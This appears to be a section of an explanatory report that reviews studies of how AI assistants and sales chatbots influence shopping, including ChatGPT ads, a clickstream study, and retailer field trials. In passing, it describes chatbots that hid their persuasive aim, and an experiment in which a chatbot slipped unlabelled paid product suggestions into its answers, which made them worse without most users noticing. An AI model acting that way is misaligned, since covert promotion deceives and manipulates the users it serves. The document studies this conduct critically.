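To measure extra sales, a company could show ads in some randomly chosen regions and not in others, then compare total sales. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring regional experiments with three measurement firms. One of them, WorkMagic, has reported a statistically significant increase in sales for a wellness brand called Dose, with new customers making 67% of the extra purchases. That percentage doesn't show how many extra purchases there were. WorkMagic also works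 with the seller of the ads, so its report is weak evidence until someone publishes the method and the size of the effect.

Judging by their prices, these ads seem to suit expensive products better than toothpaste. OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. If a click costs $3 and one click in ten produces a new customer, each customer costs $30. A manufacturer that earns $1.50 a tube would have to sell each customer 20 extra tubes to recover the money. Customers would have to keep buying the brand, which the households in the hurricane study didn't do.

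### What people do after a recommendation

Assistants also recommend brands that have not paid them. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) studied what people did after such recommendations. Its panel members, from two English-speaking markets, had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The main analysis covers people who had not searched for the recommended brand or visited its pages in the previous week.

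For each recommendation, the researchers recorded whether the person searched Google for the brand, visited its website or opened a retailer's page for it within seven days. They compared this with the same person's behaviour in three earlier weeks, which began 14, 21 and 28 days before the conversation.

| Action within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise | Rise after a passing mention |
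|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | +4.3 pp | +1.8 pp |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | +2.4 pp | +1.1 pp |
| Opened a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | +1.0 pp | +0.3 pp |

Comparing against earlier weeks accounts for a person's usual interest in the brand. But someone who asks about running watches may be shopping for one that week and would have looked at several brands anyway. So Iannelli and Ai also looked at competing brands that the assistant had not named in the same answer. In this part of the analysis, searches rose by 4.4 percentage points for the recommended brands and 0.6 points for the unnamed ones. The evidence is weakest for visits to retailers' pages, the action closest to buying. Those visits rose by 0.8 points for the recommended brands and 0.3 points for the unnamed ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

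Neither comparison rules out the possibility that the user was already interested in the recommended brand. For example, a friend's praise for a Garmin watch might lead someone to ask an assistant about it and also to search for it, whether or not the assistant recommends it. Searches still rose by 3.4 points when the researchers kept only recommendations of brands that the user had not named, but people can have a brand in mind without typing its name.

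In one of the checks, the researchers kept only people with no contact in the previous 28 days, and the rise in searches grew to 5.4 points. This result is less reassuring than it looks because all three comparison weeks fall within those 28 days. Those weeks contain no searches by definition, so every later search counts as a rise.

The researchers did not observe purchases or assign recommendations at random. They work for Scrunch AI, which sells analyses based on this kind of measurement, and they withhold the size of the panel as commercially sensitive. Other researchers can't easily check the results.

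If the estimates are right, the recommendations pushed people roughly as hard as the book chatbots that hid their aim, even though visits rose by only one percentage point. On the scale of the simple choice model, going from 0.8% to 1.8% takes a push of about 0.8, compared with 0.87 for those chatbots. The gain is small because hardly anyone would have opened the page anyway. The comparison is only rough, because the push could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.2 and visiting a page isn't the same as choosing a product.

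### Existing customers and familiar brands

Among people who already had contact with a brand, Iannelli and Ai found no clear effect of an assistant mentioning it. In the three days after the mention, these people's visits to the brand's website were 4.7 points above the usual level, but that was only about 0.4 points higher than in the three days before.

The likely reason is that the customers' own activity led to the conversation. For example, someone trying to download a film from Netflix asks the assistant for help, the assistant mentions Netflix, and the person returns to the Netflix site. Most brand mentions are of this kind, and fewer than one in ten is a recommendation. The researchers had too few recommendations to existing customers to tell whether those have a small effect.

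The study doesn't show whether an assistant can break a buying habit. It tracked people's contact with the brand the assistant named, so someone with no recent contact with that brand might have been loyal to a competitor or to no brand at all. Its measure of existing customers also misses people who buy the same toothpaste every month in a supermarket.

The earlier evidence on yogurt suggests that recommendations should help unfamiliar brands most. Iannelli and Ai found no sign of this when they used visits to a brand's Wikipedia page to measure its fame. But they chose well-known brands for the analysis, so the result is weak evidence about obscure ones.

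A separate analysis looked at beauty brands, whose products are the most like toothpaste. After any kind of mention, visits to retailers' pages rose by an estimated 2.9 points, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6. Visits to the brands' own sites did not rise. The retailer estimate includes mentions to people who were already customers.

The study also shows that ranking models by what their users do can mislead. Searches rose by 6.6 points after recommendations from ChatGPT and by 1.5 after recommendations from Gemini, but the difference was not statistically significant among people who used both. ChatGPT's users were more active on the web, even when the subject was unrelated to shopping.

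### Field trials of sales chatbots

Randomised trials in real shops avoid most of these problems. The largest ran at an international online retailer in September and October 2023. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 44,614 customers who had a question before buying one of the retailer's own products. Two thirds were randomly assigned a chatbot that could answer in any language, and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available.

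The chatbot raised sales per customer by 16.3%. The share of customers who bought something rose by 1.3 percentage points, from about 6.0% to 7.3%, while the amount each buyer spent did not change significantly. That is a persuasion rate of about 1.4%, compared with 50% in the book experiment. But everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book, while more than nine in ten of these customers bought nothing.

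Customers in the control group may have left because they were annoyed at getting no help, which would exaggerate the effect. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human agents and found that it did about as well. Customers who got the chatbot with a human as backup spent 11.5% more than those who got only humans, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

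The trial shows that a chatbot can increase a shop's sales when customers spend their own money and can go elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion, because the chatbot's job was to answer questions, and some customers may have bought because they learned that a product would fit. The researchers had no access to the conversations, so they can't separate the effect of information on sales from the effect of salesmanship. Customers did not return more products or give worse ratings afterwards, which is some evidence against high-pressure selling. Two of the researchers were consultants to the retailer during the project, and a third was its employee.

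The same retailer tested AI-written product descriptions on almost 4.8 million customers, and these raised sales by 2.1%, much less than the chatbot did. The gap doesn't show that conversation sells better than text, because people who ask a question are probably closer to buying than people who glance at a page, and the chatbot was compared with no service at all.

A smaller trial on a travel-planning website varied the chatbot's tone. Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive or Neutral?*, randomly assigned 282 users to a chatbot told to be enthusiastic, one told to be neutral, or one given no instructions about tone. Users of the enthusiastic and neutral chatbots bought more subscriptions ($5 for one trip or $29 a year) than users of the chatbot with no tone instructions. It is unclear why two opposite tones would both increase sales, and with so few users, chance may partly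 explain the result. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one increased sales.

### Advertisements inside the answer

None of these trials tested paid promotion hidden in an assistant's advice. To study it, Tang and Shin built a chatbot and had 179 people use one of three versions for everyday online tasks. One version gave ordinary answers, one included product suggestions without labeling them, and one included labeled suggestions. When someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the chatbot might suggest a particular calorie-counting app. Participants did not know the experiment was about advertising.

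In the research paper *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), half of the people who received labelled ads reported not noticing any advertising. The ads made the answers 3% to 4% worse on many tasks, yet many participants preferred the answers with ads and found them friendlier and more helpful. One participant had noticed Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers but assumed that the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy.

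These findings agree with the book experiment, in which most people also missed labelled promotion, but they are weaker evidence about sales. The study had about 60 people per version if the groups were equal, so it could detect only large differences. Tang and Shin's evidence of influence is largely what participants said about their own decisions. Some people felt angry and tricked once they noticed the disclosure, so a company that used this format might lose customers later.

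### Exposure, competition and repeated use

People's exposure to persuasive chatbots in ordinary life depends heavily on the subject, and ChatGPT's advertising rules favour shopping. OpenAI accepts no political advertising and places no ads near conversations about politics or personal health. A meal-kit company can pay to appear when someone asks for recipes, while a party has to attract voters to its own chatbot, which cost Chen and colleagues several dollars per conversation. Paid persuasion should therefore lose more of its laboratory effect in politics than in shopping, because fewer people will encounter it. This difference doesn't apply to unpaid answers, since voters can ask an assistant about an election as freely as shoppers can ask about watches.

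Competition should shrink both. In the book experiment, only one of the five books had a chatbot arguing for it. In the simple choice model, a push for one brand is subtracted from a push for its rival. If a shopper is indifferent between two brands, a push of 1.7 for the first raises the chance of choosing it from 50% to 85%. If the second brand's agent then adds a push of 1.2, that chance falls to 62%. OpenAI has begun testing ads that show several advertisers together, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*, which would let shoppers see rivals at the same time.

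Assistants also tend to name several brands in one answer. In the clickstream study, brands named second or third gained about as many searches as those named first. A shopper may search for all three but will usually buy only one, so the rise in searches probably overstates what a recommendation is worth to each brand.

Voters routinely hear from both sides, and a campaign lasts long enough for the other party to reply. A shopper can pay before a competitor is able to respond. This matters most for cheap products, because few people will open a second website to save 30 cents on toothpaste. They are more likely to compare prices for a refrigerator.

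Repeated use could weaken or strengthen an assistant's influence on purchases. Someone who buys a bad toothpaste on an assistant's advice may find out that evening and trust the assistant less next time, whereas a voter seldom finds out whether a chatbot's advice was good. Fang and colleagues also found larger effects among newer and less active customers across the retailer's AI tools, so the gains may fade as people get used to shopping there. But repeated recommendations could slowly build a lasting preference for a brand. The retailer's trial lasted two months and the clickstream study followed each recommendation for a week, both too short to observe such a change.
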